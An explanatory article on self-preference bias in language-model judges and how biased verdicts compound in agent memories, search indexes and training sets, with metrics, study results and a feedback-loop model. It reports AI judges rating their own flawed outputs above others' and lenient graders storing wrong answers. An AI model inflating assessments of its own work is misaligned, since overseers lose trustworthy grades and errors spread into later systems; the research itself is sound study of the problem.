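# How Self-Preference Bias Builds Up When Language Models Rank Their Own Memory, Search Results and Training Data

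## How a model's judgments become stored rankings, memories and training data

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. Developers now use these models to grade text as well as write it, whether to compare chatbots, sort search results or check another model's work. Many of these grades are discarded once someone has read them. Others are stored in a database and help decide what a system later retrieves or what the next model trains on, so even a small error in a stored grade can affect later inputs.

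### Judges, retrieval and memory

A language model that scores or compares text is usually called an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model), and the score, label or choice it returns is its verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common set-ups. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it is given a reference answer to compare against, which is most useful on factual tasks where the judge may lack the relevant knowledge. The instructions are written in ordinary prose. For example, one prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tells the model to correct any mistakes it finds by comparison with the reference and to finish with a rating from 1 to 10. The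 prompt also tells the model to act as an impartial judge, but this instruction doesn't guarantee impartiality.

The standard way for a system to find stored text is embedding-based retrieval. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. To search, the system computes an embedding *u* for the query and compares it with the embedding *v* of each stored passage by cosine similarity, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls toward 0 as they diverge. *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated town of AI characters, gives the example of a student discussing a chemistry test, where memories about the teacher and schoolwork should score high and memories of breakfast low. Because the score reflects topic, a wrong answer to a question can score as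 high as the right one.

Many search systems therefore add a reranker, a second, slower model that reads the query alongside each of the top candidates and reorders them. An LLM judge can do this job. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step in an agent that writes reusable coding advice for itself. After retrieval, a model call decides whether to give the agent a piece of advice or none. With this step, the share of held-out coding problems the agent solved rose by about 33 percentage points over 100 rounds. When the agent was given the top search result instead, the share rose by about 8 points. A model's judgment of retrieved text can therefore be useful, despite the problems described below.

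The last part is the memory of an agent, a language model that works in a loop, taking actions and reading their results. The agent's weights (the numbers set during training) normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns from experience has to be stored outside the model. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) write each entry in such a memory as a triple (*q*, *a*, *Q*) of the task, the agent's response, and a stored score for how useful the episode was.

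### One wrong query, two cycles

The main agent in that study answers questions about databases by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. Asadolahi and colleagues ran it through the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a public benchmark. For each question, the agent looks up the four most similar past episodes. In three separate calls, the same model drafts a plan using those episodes, turns the plan into SQL, and grades the result without seeing the correct answer. The agent then saves the episode regardless of the grade.

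To see how an error passes through such a system, suppose the manager of an online shop asks how many customers placed an order in March.

1. **Generate.** The agent writes a query that begins `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders`. This counts orders. A customer who ordered three times counts three times, and the correct query would have used `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`.
2. **Judge.** The query runs without an error and returns 1,300, a believable figure, though the shop had only 900 customers that month. The judge marks it correct.
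3. **Write.** The agent saves the question, the query and the grade as a new entry.
4. **Retrieve.** A month later the manager asks the same thing about April. The two questions differ by one word, so the March entry comes out at or near the top of the similarity ranking.
5. **Reuse.** The planner sees a near-perfect precedent with a passing grade attached, and it follows the pattern.

Reuse also starts the next cycle. The April query counts orders too. The judge found nothing wrong with this reasoning in March and has no new information, so it probably passes the query again, and the agent saves it. The store then holds two entries that agree. When the manager asks about May, they can take up two of the four places in the planner's view, where they look like independent confirmation even though one is a copy of the other.

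The agent might have made the April mistake even without memory, since the same model wrote both queries and a model that confuses orders with customers once may well do so again. The loop causes only the errors that would not have happened without the March entry, and any experiment on this subject has to separate them from the rest.

In the BIRD runs, the grader passed 90% of the agent's correct queries and 76% of the wrong ones, so a passing grade raised the odds that a query was right by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.90/0.76). The 76% figure measures leniency, the probability that a judge passes a wrong answer. A judge can be lenient without self-preference, since it might be equally lenient toward everyone's mistakes.

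### Where the verdict enters each store

The manager's query could end up in an agent's memory, a search index or a training set, and the grade serves a different purpose in each.

The designer of an agent's memory can use the model's score for each episode in several ways. The agent can save only the episodes that pass. It can save everything and use the score to move some entries up the retrieval ranking. Or it can retrieve by similarity alone and display the score beside each entry, as the BIRD agent does. In that last design, an inflated score changes how much weight the planner gives the precedents it sees, but not which ones it sees.

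A search index is the structure that lets a search engine find documents quickly. Suppose the shop adds its agent's saved queries to the index of an internal search tool, alongside queries written by human analysts. A judge could screen what goes in, rerank the results of each search, or label old results as relevant or irrelevant to train the ranking model. Reranking affects only the current search unless the engine logs what people click and learns from the log, or people copy the top result into new work and save that too. Unlike the BIRD agent's memory, the index contains human queries as well as the agent's, so a judge that favors its own writing can favor it over human writing.

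With a training set, engineers collect the queries that the judge passed and continue the model's training on them, which is called fine-tuning. If the verdicts are pairwise, they can instead train the model to produce answers more like the winners and less like the losers. Nobody looks up the March query afterward, because training replaces both retrieval and reuse. If the model picks up the habit of counting orders, that habit becomes part of its weights. This makes mistakes harder to undo. An administrator can delete a bad entry from a memory or an index, but deleting it from a training set doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

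### What the model decides in three systems

Generative Agents, the simulated town mentioned above, is the ancestor of many later designs. It had 25 characters, each with a running log of observations. When the program adds an entry, it asks the language model to rate the memory's "likely poignancy" from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. To choose memories for the next prompt, the program computes

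score = recency + importance + relevance,

after rescaling each term to run from 0 to 1. Relevance is cosine similarity, and importance is the model's rating. If the ratings in the log run from 1 to 10, the gap between a 2 and an 8 is worth 0.67, or two thirds of the whole range of relevance. The rating also affects what gets written: when the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the program prompts the model to draw general conclusions from its recent memories and stores those in the same log.

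Here the model decides how much a memory matters, not whether it is true. The recency term creates a separate small loop that doesn't involve the model's judgment. The term is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last *retrieved* the memory, so each retrieval makes the next one more likely. The scheme is from 2023 and its model is long obsolete, but most retrieval-based memories still use the formula, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). The agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also still attach a model-estimated importance score to every memory.

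*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system for agents that browse websites and fix software, in which the model comes much closer to judging correctness. After each task, the model that did the work reads the request and the record of its own actions and outputs one word, success or failure, without a reference answer. The system stores both kinds of episode. The label determines which instructions the model gets for writing up the lesson. After a success it explains why the approach worked, and after a failure it records what to avoid. For a new task, the system finds the most similar earlier task by embedding and adds the title and content of its lessons to the agent's prompt. The prompt doesn't include the label, which affects only how the advice is written. A false "success" would therefore reach the agent as a recommended strategy, without the label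 that produced it.

On the benchmark's shopping tasks, the judge's labels were correct 72.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet adding the memory still raised the agent's success rate from 39.0% to 49.7%. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different quality by flipping correct labels at random, and they found similar success rates for any accuracy between 70% and 90%. This is good evidence that such a memory can tolerate noise, but weaker evidence about bias. Random flips affect all kinds of episodes alike, while a biased judge makes the same mistake every time the same kind of task comes up.

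Hermes Agent, a product from the AI company Nous Research, keeps what it learns as skills, which Nous Research's *Skills System* describes as documents that the agent loads when it needs them. The agent reads a list of skill names and short descriptions, and opens the full text only of the skills it picks. Roughly every ten turns, a background copy of the agent reviews recent work and can write new skills or revise old ones. A maintenance routine called the curator keeps the collection from growing without end.

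By default, none of that maintenance depends on a model's judgment. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, the standard pass relies on dates. Its default settings mark a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archive it after 30, although a later passage in the documentation gives 30 and 90. Users can switch on a second pass, in which a model reads the skills that the agent created and decides one by one whether to keep, patch, merge or archive them. The reviewer is the user's main chat model unless the user chooses another, so it may well be judging skills that it wrote.

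The model's preferences have some influence even on the date-based pass, where no judge evaluates the skills. A skill counts as used when the system loads it into a conversation, either because the user asked for it by name or because the agent chose it from the list. A skill stays current if the model tends to pick it based on its description, while a better one that the model tends to pass over moves closer to being archived, though the user can restore it.

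### Why the answer key is missing

All of this would matter less if systems checked each entry against the truth before saving it. That check is possible on a benchmark such as BIRD, which has a reference query for every question, so researchers can run the agent's query and the reference query and compare the results. Asadolahi and colleagues used the references this way to measure accuracy, but hid them from the agent because a working agent wouldn't have them. The shop manager asked about March because nobody had the figure, and wouldn't have needed an agent to write a query if a correct one had already existed.

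When the agent saves its entry, it has some evidence of whether the query was right. A database will reject a malformed query, and an empty result is suspicious. The March query passes both checks because it correctly answers a different question. A human analyst could catch the mistake in a minute, but checking thousands of questions would take a lot of analysts' time, and a correction might arrive weeks after the entry had gone into use. The judge gives its verdict immediately, and ReasoningBank reports that its judge used only about 2,200 of the 53,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in an average task, or about 4%.

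So designers accept the model's verdict because the alternative is usually no verdict at all, and this often works well. How well it works depends on whether a biased verdict has only a one-time effect or leads to more errors. If nobody at the shop asks about monthly customers again, the March query produces only one wrong figure. If someone asks every month, each wrong answer may become another precedent for the next. The error rate in the memory store may also settle at a tolerable level, or a correct query may be stored and displace the bad ones.

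## Self-preference bias and how it is told apart from deserved preference

The grader in the BIRD runs graded only its own queries, so its leniency doesn't show that it favored itself. To detect self-preference bias, a researcher needs answers from at least two authors and a way to control for their quality. Otherwise, a judge may usually pick its own answers because they are better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put this in a small model. A judge's score for a response *r* is roughly

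*S*(*r*) = *Q*(*r*) + *b*(*r*),

where *Q* is the response's true quality and *b* is the judge's bias toward it. In the simplest case of self-preference, *b* is positive for the judge's own responses and zero for everyone else's. When the judge compares its own answer with a rival's, it picks its own with probability σ(δ + *b*). Here δ is the quality gap between the two answers, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The judge's win rate for itself therefore rises with δ as well as with *b*. Much of the early work compared the scores a judge gave itself with the scores it gave others, which mixes the two. (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* discussed the effect in 2023 under the name self-enhancement bias.)

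### Three ways to hold quality fixed

One approach is to let people decide which answer is better. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the bias as a difference between two rates of agreement with human voters:

bias = P(judge picks its own | humans prefer its own) − P(judge picks the other | humans prefer the other).

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions:

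| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the other |
|---|---|---|
| Humans prefer the judge's answer (50 pairs) | 45 | 5 |
| Humans prefer the other answer (50 pairs) | 20 | 30 |

The judge agrees with the humans on 45 of the 50 pairs where they prefer its answer, and on 30 of the 50 where they prefer the other one. The bias is the difference between these two rates, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A judge that made mistakes equally often in both directions would score 0, and one that underrated its own answers would score below 0.

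Wataoka and colleagues applied the formula to eight models, using a public collection of chatbot conversations with human votes. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with the voters on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer, so its bias was 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520. This version of GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the number is mostly of historical interest.

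The score of 0.520 is also hard to read as the size of the bias, because the voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If two unbiased reviewers each picked GPT-4's answer 88% of the time, independently of one another, the first would agree with the second on 88% of the pairs where the second picked GPT-4, but on only 12% of the rest. The formula would then give 0.76 for a reviewer with no bias. Real votes aren't independent, but the example shows that ordinary noise can look like favoritism when one side usually wins.

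The DBG score, from Chen, Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing win rates. (The name stands for the difference between the biased judge and a gold judge, meaning a trusted reference.) In the notation above,

DBG = E[σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)],

where E is the average over questions. In practice this is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judge picks that answer. In the 100-pair example, with the humans as the gold judge, the judge picks itself 65 times and the humans pick it 50 times, so the score is 15 points. GPT-4's counts give 2,012 against 1,960 out of 2,238, a difference of only 2.3 points. The same data therefore yield 0.520 on one measure and 0.023 on the other.

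The DBG score has the opposite weakness, because the same bias changes it less when one answer is much better than the other. With *b* = 0.4, the judge's win rate rises from 50% to about 60% when the answers are evenly matched, but only from 95.3% to 96.8% when δ is 3. The score also depends on the gold judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of three language models from outside the tested families and checked them against people's verdicts on 100 questions. The overall win rates were close (66% from the models, 63% from the people), but the models and people agreed on only 74 of the questions.

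Using the gold judge can still change the conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The gold judge gave it 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' own judgments would have suggested mild self-preference.

The third measure needs no gold judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, have a group of *J* models answer the same question, and then have each model rank all the answers. Their Answer Rank Bias for model *j* on question *q* is

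*D*(*j*, *q*) = (1/(*J* − 1)) · Σ *r*(*k*, *q*, *j*) − *r*(*j*, *q*, *j*),

where *r*(*k*, *q*, *j*) is the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer, and the sum runs over every judge except *j*. If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is +2. All the judges rank the same text, so its quality cancels out.

The measure slightly overstates how far a judge promotes its own answer. Moving one answer up a ranking pushes others down, so when every judge promotes its own answer, every answer also falls in the other judges' rankings. With eight judges, this inflates the average by one seventh.

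### How large the bias is in recent models

Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked the answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), out of a possible seven. All eight judges favored their own answers, but the size of the bias varied widely. It was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, the smallest model.

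These figures don't track answer quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the whole panel also put Opus first in 69% of all rankings, which suggests that at least some of its self-preference was deserved. Its Answer Rank Bias was 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B beat its rivals in only 18.8% of its own comparisons, but it still ranked itself higher than others did.

The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on several criteria, and these scores sometimes conflicted with the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. With Terra as the judge instead of the outside judges, its answers would therefore be less likely to enter a memory that admits entries above a fixed score, but more likely to be chosen by a system that keeps the top-ranked answer.

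The bias was about the same (1.26 positions) when the judges ranked a sample of the answers without any scoring criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when they ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not yet show how often the favored answers were clinically worse.

Tasks that a computer can check help with that kind of claim. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges that answer yes or no to one criterion at a time, such as whether a program passes a particular test. They measured how often each judge said an answer met a criterion that the answer actually failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference,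 however lenient the judge is.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it compares two small rates, since GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall and false passes were rare. A judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of everyone else's would also have a ratio of 20. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "use no commas," eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 given the sampling error. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria call for more judgment, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of between 4 and 5 points out of 100, which could be enough to change the order of leading models on a benchmark.

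Judges don't always favor their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare answers to 100 everyday requests. They used only pairs that two benchmark judges (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The bias is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer, minus the rate at which it picks a designated answer when both come from other models. Eight judges favored themselves, nine disfavored themselves and three were close to zero. The biases ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, which picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%.

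Yang and colleagues use the subtraction to cancel a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, but it probably cancels less than they intend. The baseline averages over pairs of other models' answers, with no particular style in the designated position, so a preference for length mostly averages out of it. If the judge's own answers are long, that preference remains in the first term and counts as self-preference. A judge that prefers long answers but writes unusually short ones could get a negative score for the same reason. Seven of the 20 judges also failed a basic test of telling good answers from bad ones, so their bias scores mean little.

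In the same study, Yang and colleagues cut the bias by 31.5% on average by having the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. They tested this on only four judges, all with a high bias to begin with. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, which implies an average reduction of only 10 to 19% for the other three, depending on how the average is calculated. The remedy is easy to apply, since it changes only the prompt and the number of verdicts, but it left most of the bias in place in those three judges.

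The results for image captioning are more uniform. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, collected about 1.3 million scores from twelve models that read images as well as text. After adjustments for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all twelve judges still rated their own captions above the average score they gave.

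A model's measured self-preference can change from one test to another, so none of these numbers describes a fixed trait. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavored itself in the study by Yang and colleagues. In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, it wrongly passed its own failing code 1.78 times as often as unrelated models' failing code, but showed no clear bias on IFEval or HealthBench.

### How much of the preference is deserved

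The strongest reason to doubt many of the older findings comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Better models tend to write better answers and also to judge better, so they *should* pick themselves more often. The study tested eleven judges against seven fixed rivals on math, factual knowledge and programming, and looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. It reports two quantities:

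- legitimate share = (times the judge picks its own answer and is right) / (times it picks its own answer)
- harmful rate = (times the judge picks its own answer and the rival is right) / (times the rival is right)

On the math problems, the legitimate share was about 97% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95% for Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest judges. Yet Qwen's harmful rate on the same problems was 86%, so a high legitimate share does not rule out harmful self-preference.

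The two numbers are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong when its rival is right. Suppose it is right in 960 of 1,000 disputes and wrong in 40. If it picks its own answer every time it is right, and also in 34 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, then 960 of its 994 votes for itself are deserved, or 97%. This judge is nearly harmless when used to choose the best chatbot, but it is much less helpful for deciding which answers to store, because it accepts 34 of the 40 wrong answers it could have rejected.

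Even the harmful rate doesn't prove favoritism. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a simple swap. They took questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replaced it with an equally wrong or inferior answer from another model, and asked the judge again. The measure is the average of

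*s*(own bad answer) − *s*(another model's bad answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge picks the bad answer over the same better rival. If the judge is merely confused by the question, the difference should be near zero.

Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. The remainder was unevenly distributed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 points more than it gave wrong answers from another model. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was 23 points. Each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions, and the models date from 2024. Still, the larger Qwen models showed a similar pattern on several tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance.

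Difficulty could also explain GPT-5's result on programming problems, since its rare mistakes may be the hard ones to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how often the twelve judges had graded them correctly and recomputed the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but stayed between 7 and 15 in the other three, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. For GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the ratio fell from 6 overall to about 1 among the answers that were hardest to judge, so difficulty may account for much of that model's result.

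The bias did not appear on one kind of checkable task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) asked models to accept or reject a correction to a draft, after a program had confirmed that the draft broke an instruction and that the correction fixed it. The model that wrote the draft decided in the same conversation, while a model from another family decided in a new one. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the corrections and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

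The experiment covered only 85 drafts by mid-tier models, and the outsiders varied a lot in strictness, so Guey and Bougault can't rule out an effect smaller than about 13 points. There may also be a real difference between the tasks, since a model can accept a correction without ranking a rival's work above its own.

Raw win rates therefore can't establish self-preference bias, because a model's answers may deserve to win, and the swap test removes most of the apparent bias that remained in older models. The deserved-preference objection also casts doubt on Answer Rank Bias, which holds the text fixed but doesn't control for the judge's opinions. A model that recommends a certain drug when it answers a question will probably rank answers recommending that drug more highly, including its own, while outside judges with different opinions won't. The 1.22 positions may therefore include a good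 deal of disagreement about medicine.

Whether a judge favors an answer's author or shares the author's mistake matters less for a store than for explaining the judge's behavior, because the wrong answer gets in either way. The two causes do have different effects on what else gets in. A judge that shares the mistake will also accept it from other models, while a judge that favors its own text will reject better work from them.

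### What causes the remaining bias

A judge may prefer its own writing because it recognizes it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that self-preference rose linearly with a model's ability to identify its own text. To investigate whether recognition causes self-preference, they fine-tuned models to recognize their own text almost perfectly, and also fine-tuned them on other properties that might explain the link.

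Their summarization results have not held up well under the newer control. When Roytburg and colleagues reran that experiment with the swap test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. The correlation between self-preference and self-recognition has some recent support, since Pombal and colleagues also found it.

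Both could come from something simpler, such as familiarity. A model's perplexity on a text measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and it is usually low for text the model wrote itself. Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and found that most of the judges they could test favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was their own. If familiarity is the cause, a judge can prefer its own writing without recognizing it. The researchers couldn't test this on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

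Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested the same idea on preferences between related models. On average, a judge gave each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to other families' text. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated effect of family membership by 61%, though this result is only a correlation. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was linked less strongly to perplexity than to self-recognition or answer length. Familiarity is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

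Style is easier to manipulate, and Chen, Wang and colleagues did so by having a third model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the 70B version. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias in both, presumably because their answers and preferences became more alike. These results fit the idea that judges respond to wording habits they share with the author.

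*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference using selections that contained none of the models' own writing. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas that would work together from the same list of 200 one-sentence ideas, then scored the selections without knowing who had made them. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection half the time, five times the rate expected by chance. But the judges didn't favor their own selections once the analysis adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score (the estimated bias was +0.003 points on a seven-point scale).

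The bias returned when Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model," sometimes falsely. The first label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points over the second, depending on the criterion, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect on the scores.

This seems to conflict with the medical study, where showing the judges each author's name slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 positions. But the labels differ. "Your own" directly identifies the work as the model's, whereas a product name does so only if the model connects that name with itself, and it may also evoke the product's reputation. Either way, hiding names gives little protection when the judge reads the full text, because nearly all of the bias was there before the names appeared. The wording of the prompt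 may matter more. When an agent reviews its memory, instructions that call the entries its own past work apply the kind of label that raised scores in the story experiment.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason before it decides reduced the harmful rate, especially with models trained to reason at length. Later results are mixed. Under the swap test, reasoning reduced self-preference in some judges but increased it in the Qwen models, and Yang and colleagues also saw slight increases in some of their judges.

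### Family preference, leniency and source bias

Three other biases can produce similar-looking results, and each can occur without self-preference.

Family preference is favoritism toward a related model's work. To separate it from self-preference, Awuni and colleagues used judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and never showed a judge its own text. The judges compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. A judge may support its own family more than the others because that family writes better answers, so the difference in support doesn't by itself show favoritism. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

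Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much different judges supported the same model family's answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, which is close to even, but the other three judges gave them only 42.1%, so Yi's bias was 7.6 points. Qwen's was the same. The average over the four families was 6.7 points, with a range from 3.4 to 8.4. Adjusting for human opinions of the answers barely changed the estimate. The models are a few generations old, but the result is a reason not to use a model from the same family as an outside judge.

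A model can also favor its own answers without favoring those of related models. On HealthBench, after Pombal and colleagues subtracted each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high and its relative GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points too low. The reference was a panel vote that included GPT-oss-120B, so the second number may partly reflect how that model rated itself. General leniency can't explain this result, and neither can a preference for models in the same family. A preference for AI-written over human-written text can't explain it either, because the comparison included no human-written answers.

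Gemma 3 12B was lenient but showed almost no self-preference. About a quarter of its verdicts on the programming problems were wrong, but it passed its own failing code at nearly the same rate as failing code from unrelated models (a ratio of 0.97).

Source bias is a search system's tendency to rank model-written text above equally relevant human text. It can occur even when the system ranks with an embedding model, which generates no text and so can't be favoring its own writing.

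The contents of the store determine which of these biases can do damage. The shop's agent memory holds only the agent's own queries, so the grader can be too lenient there, but it has no competing queries to reject. The search index also holds the analysts' queries, so source bias and self-preference are possible there too. If the shop buys a second agent built on a related model, family preference can also give that agent's queries an advantage over the analysts'.

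## When a one-time bias compounds, and what recommender systems show

Suppose the judge in the shop's search tool slightly prefers the agent's queries to the analysts', although both sets of queries are equally good. If the tool shows the agent's queries 52% of the time instead of 50%, probably nobody will notice. But the bias could compound, growing beyond its one-time effect because its results feed the next round. The argument that this will happen has five premises.

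1. The judge overrates one class of items relative to another. If the judge is only noisy, neither class has a built-in advantage, although one can still take over a small store by luck. Leniency alone isn't enough. The lenient grader in the BIRD runs still passed right queries more often than wrong ones, so a memory that saved only what it passed would hold a smaller share of wrong queries than the agent wrote.
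2. The system stores the verdict, or something that depends on it. Otherwise the judge repeats the same mistake in each new comparison, and the effect stays at 52%.
3. The stored verdict raises the favored items' exposure, meaning how often the system retrieves and uses them. If the system saves scores but never ranks by them or shows them to anyone, they do no harm.
4. Exposure leads to more items of the same class, as when an agent reads its old queries and writes new ones like them. If the shop's employees read search results but never save anything new, the favored queries keep their advantage, but it doesn't grow.
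5. No independent signal undoes the error. An independent signal is evidence about quality whose errors don't follow the judge's, such as a correction from an analyst who checked the sales records. If the system has one, the outcome depends on whether the corrections outpace the bias.

### How fast a 10% advantage grows

In the simplest model, two classes of equally good items each start with half of the store. The system shows items in proportion to their number times a weight, which is 1 for the ordinary class and *w* = 1.1 for the favored one. If the favored class has a share *s* of the store, its exposure is

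*e* = *ws* / (*ws* + 1 − *s*).

When *s* is one half, this is 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. Without feedback, it stays there.

Suppose each round's exposure determines the next round's store. A class that gets 52.4% of the uses produces 52.4% of the new items, and the old items disappear. The odds in favor of the class, *s*/(1 − *s*), then grow by a factor of 1.1 per round, reaching about 2.6 to 1 after 10 rounds and about 117 to 1 after 50.

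| Exposure of the favored class | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| New items replace the store | 52.4% | 72.2% | 99.2% |
| New items join the store, and nothing leaves | 52.4% | 56.9% | 60.5% |
| New items replace the store, but an unbiased judge gives half the verdicts | 51.2% | 62.0% | 92.0% |

The 99% figure depends mainly on full replacement. If the system keeps everything, and each round adds as many items as the store held at the start, the original items slow the share's growth and each new batch is a smaller part of the store than the last. The share still rises, because nothing reduces it, but exposure takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 72%. An agent memory that never deletes anything is closer to this case, while a model trained only on its predecessor's output is closer to full replacement.

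Proportional exposure is another of the model's assumptions, and it may understate how much the bias builds up. If a search tool shows only the top result, and the judge consistently scores the agent's queries slightly higher, those queries can get all the exposure in the first round. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a similar example with indistinguishable photos of healthcare workers, two thirds labeled as nurses and the rest as doctors. A classifier that picks the most likely label labels everyone a nurse, while one that picks labels at random in the original proportions preserves the split.

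In the model, the two classes are also equally good, which makes the bias harder to correct. An unbiased second judge does not prefer the analysts' queries, so it only dilutes the first judge's preference. If it gives half of the verdicts, the weight falls to about 1.05 and the takeover comes later. Bringing the share back down requires something tied to the right mix, such as a steady supply of new human queries. If the favored items are worse, quality checks do counteract the bias. A check that removes 10% of the favored items each round, and none of the others, changes the growth factor to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the favored share slowly falls.

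### Recommenders that retrain on their own results

Researchers have studied such loops longest in recommender systems, which choose the products, songs or videos that a website shows each user. People can click only on what they see, and their clicks become the system's next training data.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, separated the one-time effect from the compounding one. They simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user picked one, guided by their own preferences and by its position in the recommended list. They trained each recommender either a single time, halfway through the simulation, or in every round after a short start-up period. They measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap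 under perfect recommendations.

After a single training, users' choices overlapped slightly more than the ideal level, and then the difference disappeared. With repeated training, every system except the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in utility (how much users valued what they picked). Users who got the least value generally had the most overlap with their nearest neighbors. Users always gave honest feedback based on their own tastes, but the loop still narrowed their choices because the system decided which items they were likely to give feedback on.

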